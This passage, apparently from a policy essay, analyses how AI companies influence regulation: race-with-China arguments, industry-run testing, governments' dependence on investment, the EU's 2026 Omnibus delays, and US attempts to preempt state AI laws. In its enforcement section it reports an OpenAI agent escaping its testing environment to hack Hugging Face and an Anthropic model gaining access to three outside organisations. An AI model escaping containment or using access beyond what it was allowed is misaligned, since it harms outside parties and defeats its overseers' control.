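Alongside the mechanisms, 16 articles included the argument that regulation stifles innovation, 15 that it is red tape, and 12 that it harms competitiveness. Other common arguments appealed to the national interest, including the fear of losing an AI race. This appeal is a good candidate for hegemony, because it presents a delay for a company as a loss for the whole country.

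### Whether regulation loses the race with China

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI (2025) warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said one of China's advantages was an "ability to benefit from regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states", meaning that state laws are easier to enforce against American developers than against Chinese ones. Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a "global AI competition".

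OpenAI cited the AI race to argue for overriding state laws, training on copyrighted work, building more infrastructure and using more AI in government. OpenAI wants all of these policies, which is a reason to be suspicious of the argument, but it could still be right.

It is also unclear who persuaded whom. President Trump made American dominance in AI official policy in January, two months before OpenAI submitted its comments, and OpenAI quoted his order on its first page. When the White House (2025) published the comments, it declared that "America is, and must remain, the global leader in AI technology". Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute, also wrote of American competitiveness and of protecting people "without stifling innovation". The institute may have adopted the industry's language without being paid to, as Gramsci would expect, but anyone who answers a government's request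 for ideas about American leadership has a reason to write in those terms.

Later that year, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the finished plan's recognition of how critical AI is to the national interest. The plan used the language the company had wanted, though the administration was already using it.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the argument for deregulating AI, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He identifies three premises and rejects them all: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers down considerably, and that the lead makes a country safer overall.

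Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead disappears that fast, a country that gives up safety to gain one gets very little in return. But gaps on a test also shrink as models approach full marks. Two models that score 98% and 96% are two points apart, even if the second took a year longer to reach its score.

A short lead can be valuable too. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to search for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products. A six-month lead would give defenders that long to repair such flaws before a rival had a similar model. If AI does more of AI research, a developer with a better model might also improve its models faster, so that a small lead grows.

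Abiri answers the second premise by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can help innovation. He relies partly on environmental law, where a review of the research found generally small effects on competitiveness. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) supports his argument with a theoretical model of a general-purpose AI developer and the specialist companies that adapt its technology. In the model, suitable minimum standards for both can raise safety and performance above unregulated levels, because the standards commit each side to doing its share. Weak standards for the specialists alone can reduce safety. The model shows that good rules needn't slow development, but it can't show whether California's or Europe's rules do. Environmental law is also an imperfect guide, because a delay of a few months matters less to a car maker than to an AI laboratory.

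How much a rule slows a developer depends on what it requires. If a government took 30 days to approve each new model, a developer that released four models a year and had to stop work during each review would lose four months a year. If the developer could continue its research during the reviews, customers would wait longer for each model but the research would hardly slow down. Publishing a safety plan would delay neither the research nor the releases. The race argument is therefore much stronger against compulsory approval, or against dozens of conflicting state laws, than against a transparency law.

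Abiri is most convincing on the third premise. He argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and misinformation easier in the near term, puts biological weapons within more people's reach later, and eventually encourages countries to deploy systems they can't control. A country's own models could cause all of these harms, so staying ahead of China wouldn't prevent them.

It doesn't follow that one country should hold back alone. Suppose that dropping its safety rules gains a country three points at its rival's expense, and costs both countries two points each in accidents and misuse. The first country's results would be:

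| | Rival keeps its rules | Rival drops its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps its rules | 0 | −5 |
| Country drops its rules | +1 | −4 |

Whatever its rival does, the country is a point better off without rules. But if both countries drop their rules, each ends up with −4 instead of 0. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation", though in this example the race argument is also correct about what each country should do on its own. The conclusion changes if a country that drops its rules loses four points from its own accidents. That is more than it gains from the lead, so it should keep its rules even if its rival doesn't. Abiri and the companies disagree mainly about which of these examples is closer to reality, and nobody has good measurements of either the harm or the lead.

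The argument that America must win the AI race against China has not always succeeded. In 2025 its supporters warned that America would lose without a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium, but it never became law.

### Safety techniques in place of oversight

Companies can also respond to a proposed rule by offering a technical solution. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that techniques meant to protect people can also reduce regulation.

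Some privacy techniques help a company avoid existing law. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to find out whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop, without showing each other their raw data. Privacy laws usually cover data that could identify a person, so a company can argue that encrypted data falls outside them. In 2021 Google told the EU that similar techniques would make it impossible to give officials direct access to some AI systems' datasets, as the draft AI Act required.

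Yew and Judge also describe techniques that influence future law, including evaluations, which test what a model can do or how safely it behaves. The large laboratories have promised to add safeguards if their models reach certain levels of capability in these tests. But in 2024 Anthropic told California's legislators that the immaturity of the science of evaluation was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a circular pattern in which the tests count as reliable enough to support voluntary promises but never as mature enough for a law, while companies help pay for the research that is supposed to improve them.

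The two claims are compatible because a company can replace a bad test within a month, while a legislature might need years to amend one written into a statute. But this is only a reason to keep particular tests out of the law. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, is binding without fixing every test in advance. Anthropic was therefore not using its 2024 argument as an excuse to oppose every binding rule, though the argument does fit a preference for rules that let companies choose their own tests.

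Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people, and they don't show that lawmakers dropped a requirement because a company offered a technique instead. Their closest example concerns open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Google asked the EU to leave it out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts many open-source systems. But universities and volunteer programmers also had reasons to want the exemption.

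### Testing models with the companies' help

Government institutes that test AI models depend on the companies they are supposed to check. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on research and testing. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, saw the agreements as a sign that companies had convinced the government to be guided by their expertise.

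The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Platformer reports that less than a year later, the administration gave the centre the job of reviewing new models.

A testing institute without legal powers needs a company's permission to see a model before release, and may need its help to learn how the model was trained. Yew and Judge note that, for security and intellectual property reasons, Britain's institute often doesn't publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them, so the public can't distinguish a model that passed from one that failed and went on sale anyway. The problem here is too little information, the opposite of the one Wagner describes. A legal right to inspect models might solve it, but limits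 on what companies may submit wouldn't.

Companies can bargain with this access. In its Action Plan submission, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which the government would receive "learnings and access" and companies would get relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures, with liability protection for those that took part. A government with the legal power to inspect models wouldn't have to offer anything in return. The proposal is good evidence that OpenAI saw access as something to trade, though Congress would have had to agree to override the state laws.

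Technical standards create a similar dependence. A law might require "adequate" safeguards and leave a committee to decide what is adequate. If people make 10,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model, a standard that requires it to refuse 95% of them allows 500 to succeed, while a 99% standard allows 100. Few legislators will read the clause that sets this percentage, and many of the engineers who could write it work for developers. Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found outsized industry influence over European standards, and make a similar complaint about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

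The usual defence of industry influence is that regulators can't do their job without the industry's knowledge. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) argue that governments move much more slowly than AI develops and have little money to keep up. They propose a market in which private regulators would supervise AI companies. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.

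*Regulatory Markets* (2023) develops the idea of private regulators that companies pay and governments oversee. It accepts that relying on information from industry can lead to capture, and that private regulators might help their clients cheat. Yew and Judge compare these regulators to credit rating agencies, which had a strong incentive to give good ratings to the banks that hired them. The advantage is that a government would watch five or ten regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies, and could compare the regulators' reports.

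Excluding the AI industry wouldn't make a regulator neutral. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, the healthcare industry and many others. These groups could press a central regulator to hold AI back for their own benefit, and they also have expertise to offer.

Regulators need the industry's knowledge, but they can check what companies tell them. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government, which would let officials repeat a company's tests. Repeating the tests also takes enough compute to run the models, which most governments would have to rent from the companies. It would be cheaper to set the dominant firms against one another, as Wagner suggests, so that each has a reason to expose weak points in the others' evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic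 already disagree about regulation, and each employs people who could check the other's claims.

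## Influence through governments' dependence on investment

Governments need economic growth, and private investors decide much of what gets built. Investors therefore have what political scientists call structural power, meaning that officials may avoid a rule that would drive investment away even if no company lobbies them, funds their campaigns or supplies their evidence.

### Why officials need investors

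The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave a well-known version of the argument in "The Market as Prison" (1982). When a government adopts a reform that businesses dislike, businesses invest and hire less, and the government takes the blame for the lost jobs. This can happen without any business intending to punish the government, because each only has to decide that a new factory no longer looks profitable. Lindblom had written about the "privileged position of business" in 1977. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* uses the phrase to explain how the government of Brandenburg, a German state, dealt with Tesla when the company opened a factory there.

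Marxists reached a similar idea while arguing about Miliband's instrumental theory. Nicos Poulantzas started the argument with *The Problem of the Capitalist State* (1969), a critical review of Miliband's book. According to the encyclopaedia article *Miliband–Poulantzas debate*, Poulantzas saw the state as a structure that sustains capitalism in the long run and has some independence from every class, including business owners. He called this independence "relative autonomy". A government that had it could impose price controls that reduced most companies' profits for a while but helped business as a whole.

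In his 1977 essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (republished by Jacobin magazine), the sociologist Fred Block argued that this account doesn't explain what would stop a government from using its independence against business. If the answer is that business owners would notice and step in, the account must assume that they are united and politically skilled, which makes it much the same as the instrumental theory.

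Block's own answer was a division of labour between business owners and the people who run the government, whom he calls state managers. Owners look after their profits and mostly don't think about what capitalism needs to survive. State managers have to think about it because they depend on a healthy economy for tax revenue, loans and public support, which falls when unemployment rises. Since private investment largely determines how well the economy does, investors together have a veto over policy, even though nobody coordinates them.

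The veto works through business confidence, the sum of investors' judgements about the political and economic climate. In the typical pattern Block describes, a left-wing government wins an election and attempts large reforms, and speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. If the government continues, it has to control prices, imports and the movement of money. Business owners then stop investing, unemployment rises and the government either gives up its reforms or falls. Block considers conspiracies against the government "basically superfluous" and calls lobbying and campaign donations "icing on the cake", because officials would mostly avoid such policies without them.

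But governments have regulated business more and more over the past century. Block attributes this mainly to pressure from workers and to officials who gain power when the state grows. He thinks officials choose concessions that upset investors least and increase their own power most. The largest reforms come during wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a depression, for example, investment is already so low that a threat to reduce it has little force.

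If Block is right, officials will weaken an AI rule when they expect it to reduce investment, whether or not anyone lobbies them. A government that keeps such a rule despite expecting to lose a lot of investment would be evidence against the theory.

### Taxes that don't reduce investment

Structural power depends on investment falling when a government takes more from business. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to test whether investment must fall. They found that with the right taxes and transfers, investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between workers and owners.

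A tax on the profits that a company doesn't invest shows how this can work. Suppose a company has $100 million in profit and the tax rate is 40%. If it pays the money to its shareholders now, they keep $60 million. If it invests the money at a 10% return and pays out $110 million next year, they keep $66 million. Their return is still 10%, exactly as it would be without the tax:

return = (1 − t)(1 + r) / (1 − t) − 1 = r

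Here t is the tax rate and r is the return before tax. The tax reduces what shareholders receive in both years by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the decision to invest. An ordinary profit tax of 40%, with no deduction for investment, would reduce the return to 6%, so some projects would no longer be worthwhile.

The result changes if investors expect the tax to rise. Suppose the rate is 20% this year and will be 40% next year. Shareholders would keep $80 million of an immediate payment, but only $66 million if the company invested the money and paid them next year, so the company has a strong reason to pay out its profits now. After the rate has risen to 40%, investing earns 10% again.

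Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore concluded that the theory is false in a static sense but may be true in a dynamic one, because a policy that does no harm to investment once it is in force can still reduce investment while people wait for it. *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski, 1995) found much the same when capital can move freely between countries. Mobility limits governments more only if investors expect taxes to rise.

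This seriously weakens the claim that governments can't take much from the owners of capital. The remaining danger is uncertainty, which a government could reduce by acting quickly and keeping the policy stable. Both are difficult in a democracy, because legislatures debate for years and the next election may change the policy again.

A safety rule differs from a tax on uninvested profits because a company can't reduce its duties by investing more. But the cost of complying may still be too small to affect investment. A company that plans to spend $5 billion on a data centre won't cancel it over a $10 million compliance bill, though it might if the law banned the models the data centre would train. The theory is much more plausible for such a ban than for a duty to publish a safety plan.

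### How much growth depends on data centres

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which gives officials a reason to worry about discouraging it. But investment adds to growth only when it increases. For example, if AI investment rose from $500 billion to $800 billion in a year and half of the increase paid for imported equipment, the other $150 billion would add half a percentage point to growth in a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's. If that economy grew by 2%, AI investment would account for a quarter of its growth.

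If companies spend $800 billion again the following year, AI investment adds nothing to growth, even though spending is still at its highest level. Companies could therefore hurt a government's economic record without cutting their spending, and a rule that only slowed the expansion would also hurt it.

This way of counting can also exaggerate how much a government depends on AI. Without the boom, some of the same engineers, electricity and money would have gone into other projects. If those projects would have added $100 billion, AI's net contribution was only $50 billion, or less than 0.2 points. But officials act on what they believe, so a company that persuades them to use the larger figure gains structural power through its control of information.

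Ownership of compute is also more concentrated than in Block's account, which describes thousands of investors making separate decisions. When five companies own most of the world's AI compute, one chief executive can tell a minister which project a bill would endanger. That is deliberate lobbying, but it works because the government needs the investment. To separate structural power from lobbying, a researcher would need evidence, such as an internal forecast of lost investment, that officials had softened a bill before any company objected.

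Competition between AI companies may weaken their power to block laws by threatening to withhold investment. A company that stops expanding because it dislikes a new law risks falling behind its rivals, so it may keep building while objecting to the law. If the law applies equally to all of its rivals, it has even less reason to stop. But a company can keep investing and still move the investment to another state or country.

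### Bargaining before and after construction

The economist Raymond Vernon noticed that a foreign company has the most power over a government before building anything. Once the company has dug a mine, for example, it can't take the mine away, so the government can demand better terms. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

Suppose a company would earn $1.5 billion over the life of a data centre in its favourite state and $1.3 billion in its second choice, which charges no tax on the equipment. The favourite state can charge up to $200 million in tax before the company goes elsewhere. Once the company has built there, it has spent $4 billion on buildings and power equipment that it can't move and could sell for only $1 billion. Leaving would cost it another $3 billion, so in principle the state could now charge up to $3.2 billion.

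The company will expect this and may ask for a guarantee of low taxes before it builds. A state that broke its promises would also find it harder to attract the next data centre. Even so, Vernon's theory predicts that companies will get their best terms before construction and that governments will be tougher afterwards.

Tax exemptions for data centres illustrate what companies can get at the first stage. If the data centre in the example holds $6 billion of chips and the favourite state has a 6% sales tax, the full tax would be $360 million. The state has to give up at least $160 million to win the project. If it exempts the chips completely, it gives up another $200 million unnecessarily, because the company would have come anyway. The state can't easily avoid this mistake, since only the company knows how much it prefers the first site to the second. If the data centre created 200 permanent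 jobs, the full exemption would cost $1.8 million per job.

If both states charged the full tax, the company would still choose its favourite site and pay $360 million. It saves money only because the states compete, and it may not have to lobby either of them. This is a simple case of structural power, although a company that asks two governors to bid against each other is using that power deliberately.

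Companies that own data centres keep more bargaining power than those that own mines because chips become outdated after a few years, and the company can install the replacements in the same building or somewhere else. If replacing the chips in the example would bring another $360 million in sales tax, the state may have to negotiate again. A laboratory that rents its compute can move even more easily, since the cloud company is left with the building when the contract ends.

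### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

Governments' dependence on investment is less likely to give developers influence over the EU's AI Act than over a tax on data centres. The Act applies to models offered in the EU wherever they were built, so a developer could avoid it only by giving up its European customers. If those customers brought in $10 billion a year, half of it profit, leaving would cost the developer $5 billion a year. Few developers would do that to save $100 million in compliance costs.

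A threat to withhold one product is more believable. If a new assistant would bring in $400 million a year from Europe, delaying it there by three months would cost the developer about $100 million in revenue. European companies would have to wait for a tool their American competitors already had, and officials might worry about that more than the developer would worry about the lost revenue.

It isn't obvious what the theory predicts for Europe. Since nearly all frontier training takes place in the United States and China, the EU had little existing investment to lose by regulating. But it also wanted AI companies to invest more, and Vernon's argument suggests that a government is weakest when it is still trying to attract investment. Because the theory fits both a strict law and a lenient one, it can't explain either without evidence of what officials expected to happen.

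The best early test of this influence came in late 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). France and Germany then resisted strict rules for these models. France was home to Mistral, a young developer that hoped to compete with the American laboratories.

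Structural power could explain this resistance, because both governments wanted an AI industry of their own and may have thought that strict rules would drive investors away. But lobbying by Mistral could have produced the same position. If French officials opposed the rules before Mistral asked them to, structural power becomes a more likely explanation.

Whatever caused the resistance, the law still imposed binding duties. Its lighter duties for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations help smaller developers, but without the negotiators' drafts nobody can say how much of that relief France and Germany won.

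The Act left many details to a code of practice, which appeared in 2025. Developers can use the code to show that they comply, but it gives them less legal protection than a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has officially recognised. If a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators must presume that it complies with the part of the law that the standard covers.

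Critics such as Birhane and colleagues have complained about the industry's influence over the code. Such influence would have come through the companies' access and expertise. Structural power would instead mean that the drafters weakened a clause because they feared losing investment or products, even if the companies hadn't asked for the change.

### What Europe delayed in 2026

The Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Negotiators hoped to agree in late April 2026, but according to Mondaq they disagreed about products that other EU safety laws already cover. They reached a deal in early May. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the rules it postponed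 would have applied.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
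| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for loans, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A frontier developer may supply the model inside such a system, but many of the companies that gain from the delay are software firms and manufacturers.

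The amendments also changed some duties permanently. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Act no longer applies directly to most AI in machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simpler quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest.

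The amendments were less generous to the largest AI companies. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained exclusive authority over most AI systems that a corporate group builds on its own models. It also became responsible for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, and it can inspect companies' premises. Companies may still welcome the change, since one regulator is easier to deal with than authorities in 27 countries.

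Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Digital Omnibus's changes to the AI Act are "more cosmetic than real" and mostly buy time. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, is complaining that the EU did too little for business. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) likewise warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause.

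The delay might even work against its purpose. By Przeworski and Wallerstein's reasoning, the longer companies wait for a costly rule, the longer it can discourage investment. On the other hand, a company that puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company could therefore respond to the coming rules by finishing its product sooner.

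### Why the EU changed its timetable

The official reason for the delay is that the EU wasn't ready. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Many national authorities were late too. Without standards, a company would have to guess what the law's general requirements meant for its product, and might pay for the wrong tests.

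This is a good explanation for postponing the high-risk rules, but missing standards don't always lead to a delay. The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models, yet the duties for those models started on time. Developers could use the code of practice instead, and one office in Brussels could supervise them. The high-risk rules needed authorities and testing bodies across the Union, so a substitute would have been harder to arrange.

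Missing standards also can't explain the permanent changes. A company can train its staff in AI without a technical standard, and machinery makers would have needed only more time if late standards had been their only problem. Industry may also have influenced the standards. If companies' engineers slowed the work on them, those companies would have obtained their delay by holding up the standards.

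Direct lobbying is a plausible explanation for the machinery exemption, because the exemption helps a specific industry. It is a less plausible explanation for the delay if the lobbyists worked for frontier developers, who would have gained most from a delay to the duties for general-purpose models and didn't get one. Their lobbying may still have prevented a worse outcome for the developers, since nobody knows what the amendments would have looked like without it.

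Pressure from the US government is a weak explanation for the same reason. Most of the largest frontier developers are American, so Washington would presumably want relief for them first, but the Omnibus gave the Commission more authority over their products. American pressure could have more effect on how strictly the Commission uses that authority, which wouldn't appear in the text of the law.

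Officials' own fear of falling behind explains more. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" when the Council adopted it, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Council traces the policy to reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi on the European economy, and to a 2024 declaration in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission has since proposed ten simplification packages, on subjects including farming, chemicals, defence and cars. AI companies can't have been the main reason for most of these.

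The missing standards probably explain why the EU had to act before August 2026, and the fear of falling behind explains why it also made the law lighter. That fear fits Block's idea of business confidence better than it fits the idea that a few compute owners hold power, because European officials were worried about investment across the whole economy, and frontier developers were a small part of it. Even this interpretation is uncertain, because a minister can talk about competitiveness without believing that a particular rule would reduce investment.

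The Omnibus closely matches one of Block's predictions, since officials reduced the burden on business and increased their own power in the same law. But his theory doesn't easily explain the original AI Act. The EU adopted it in 2024 without the kind of war, depression or reconstruction that he thought large reforms required, and legislators made it stricter for frontier developers than the Commission had proposed. The stricter duties were still in place two years later, even though officials were openly worried about competitiveness.

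Block's defenders could reply that the duties cost too little to frighten investors, which is probably true for a company that spends billions on compute. But that would make the theory much less useful for predicting frontier safety rules, because most rules governments have seriously considered cost little compared with the investment. Structural power may matter more for proposals that governments rarely consider seriously, such as a limit on how much compute anyone may use to train a model.

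### Enforcement since August 2026

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which include evaluating the models itself, began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

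In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that he also raised the possibility of withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases.

Then in October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the law's enforcement and linked it to incidents at the two companies. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026),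 the AI Office sent the questions after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The answer could depend on which versions of the models were available in the EU, which the Commission wouldn't say. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

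A request for information from the AI Office would put little investment at risk, so it would barely test the theory. Ordering a popular model off the market would test it more, because the order would hurt both the developer and every European company that had built products on the model. Vernon expected governments to gain power over a mining company once it had built the mine, but an AI developer may instead gain power over governments as its customers find it harder to switch.

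## What happens when the public pays attention

Companies influence officials through lobbying, expertise and the promise of investment. Officials also need votes, so a company's influence may depend on how many voters are following the issue. Political scientists call the attention voters give an issue its salience.

### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers care a great deal about whether a hostile buyer can take over their company, but most voters find the subject dull. Culpepper found that managers generally got the takeover rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Executive pay made headlines, and managers lost some of their control over the rules on it.

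According to Culpepper, when few voters care about a technical subject, a politician gains little by studying it, so she relies on the managers who already know it. Journalists do the same. Once the subject is in the news, a politician can win votes by learning about it and disagreeing with the managers.

Suppose a legislator has 300,000 voters, and an industry will pay for advertisements worth 1,000 votes if she supports a clause it wants. If only 300 people would vote against her because of the clause, supporting it gains her votes overall. If the clause becomes well known and 9,000 people would vote against her because of it, she loses votes by supporting it, even with the advertisements.

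Culpepper also separates formal rules, such as statutes, from informal ones, such as voluntary codes:

| | Informal rules | Formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Few voters care | The industry largely governs itself | Officials and lobbyists negotiate the details |
| Many voters care | Organised groups, such as employers and unions, bargain | Parties compete for votes, and business has the least advantage |

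If he is right, owners of compute should do best in the committees that write technical standards and worst when voters decide a question themselves.

E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that politics resembles a street fight in which the crowd often decides who wins. The losing side therefore has a reason to seek public attention, while the winning side would rather keep the fight private.

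Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) found that business often lost on the issues that united it. The book used the positions that the US Chamber of Commerce took between 1953 and 1996. Those issues tended to be visible and partisan, so public opinion and elections mostly decided them. Narrower issues, such as a tax break for one industry, get much less attention.

It is hard to show that attention itself causes the losses, because an issue often becomes prominent when people dislike a proposal, and their dislike might have defeated it anyway. Comparing the same proposal before and after the public noticed it helps, and federal preemption of state AI laws comes close to allowing this comparison.

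### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill of more than 1,000 pages that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive opposed it in public, as did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

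On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). House members had to accept or reject the whole budget, while senators voted on the moratorium alone. The Senate result looks like quiet politics turning noisy, though this difference may also help explain it. The margin exaggerates the opposition too, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose.

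The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium were not all against preemption. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, who led that effort, objected to overriding state laws without replacing them. She later made her own proposal, which would require large developers to manage catastrophic risks and would override state laws on the same subject, according to a summary from her office.

Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. State officials objected again, and the leaders left it out. Days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House released a framework, which has no legal force, asking Congress for a "minimally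 burdensome national standard".

The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, included a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that "development" covered everything a developer does before deploying a model. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two lead sponsors, said in an explanatory document (2026) that it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

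Opponents of the draft tried to draw in the public, as Schattschneider would have predicted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

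On 23 July the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, decide what their own agencies buy and regulate how people use AI.

In return, developers would accept more federal duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers, all for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development would have to publish a safety framework and pass a yearly audit. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that falls below California's $500 million revenue threshold. The largest developers would also have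 to hire a licensed outside evaluator, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee in September. On 19 November, 16 days after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws stay in force. She hadn't released the full text by the end of November. The bill will expire if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

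The visibility ratings in this table are rough judgements. Culpepper's own method, counting newspaper articles, would be more reliable.

| Attempt | Venue | Visibility | Owners' positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Low in the House, high in the Senate | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta for, Anthropic against | House passed it, Senate removed it 99 to 1 |
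| Defence bill, late 2025 | Annual bill that must pass | High | Leading the Future wanted a national standard | Leaders left it out |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | President | High | Industry groups mostly for | In force, but overrides no state law by itself |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Advice to Congress | Moderate | Trade groups mostly for | Not a law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | House draft | Moderate | Divided | Sponsors returned with a narrower bill |
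| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | House bill | Low | Unclear | In committee |
| Floor preemption, 19 November 2026 | Summary of a revised bill | Low | Unclear | Full text not published by the end of November |

Congress hasn't passed preemption of state AI laws in any form, but most proposals fail anyway, so this is weak evidence that public attention defeated the owners. The changes to the proposals are more informative, because each version was further from what most owners wanted. The proposals went from a ten-year moratorium to a three-year moratorium on rules for AI development, then to preemption on three subjects, and then to a federal floor that states could exceed.

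Public attention may not have caused every change. The last one came just after Democrats won the House, and a sponsor who needs Democratic votes in January has a good reason to protect Democratic states' laws, whether or not voters have heard of the bill.

### What a floor would do for developers

Suppose the federal rule is at 6 on the earlier scale, where 10 is the strictest. One state has a rule at 8, another has one at 4 and a third has none. The rules in each state would be:

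| | Strict state | Lenient state | State with no rule | Strictest rule a national developer faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Full preemption | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Floor preemption | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

A developer that sells the same model everywhere usually has to satisfy the strictest state. Full preemption of state law gives it some relief, but a federal floor leaves stricter state rules in place and adds federal duties. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for large technology companies, might therefore prefer no bill to this one. The CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July version.

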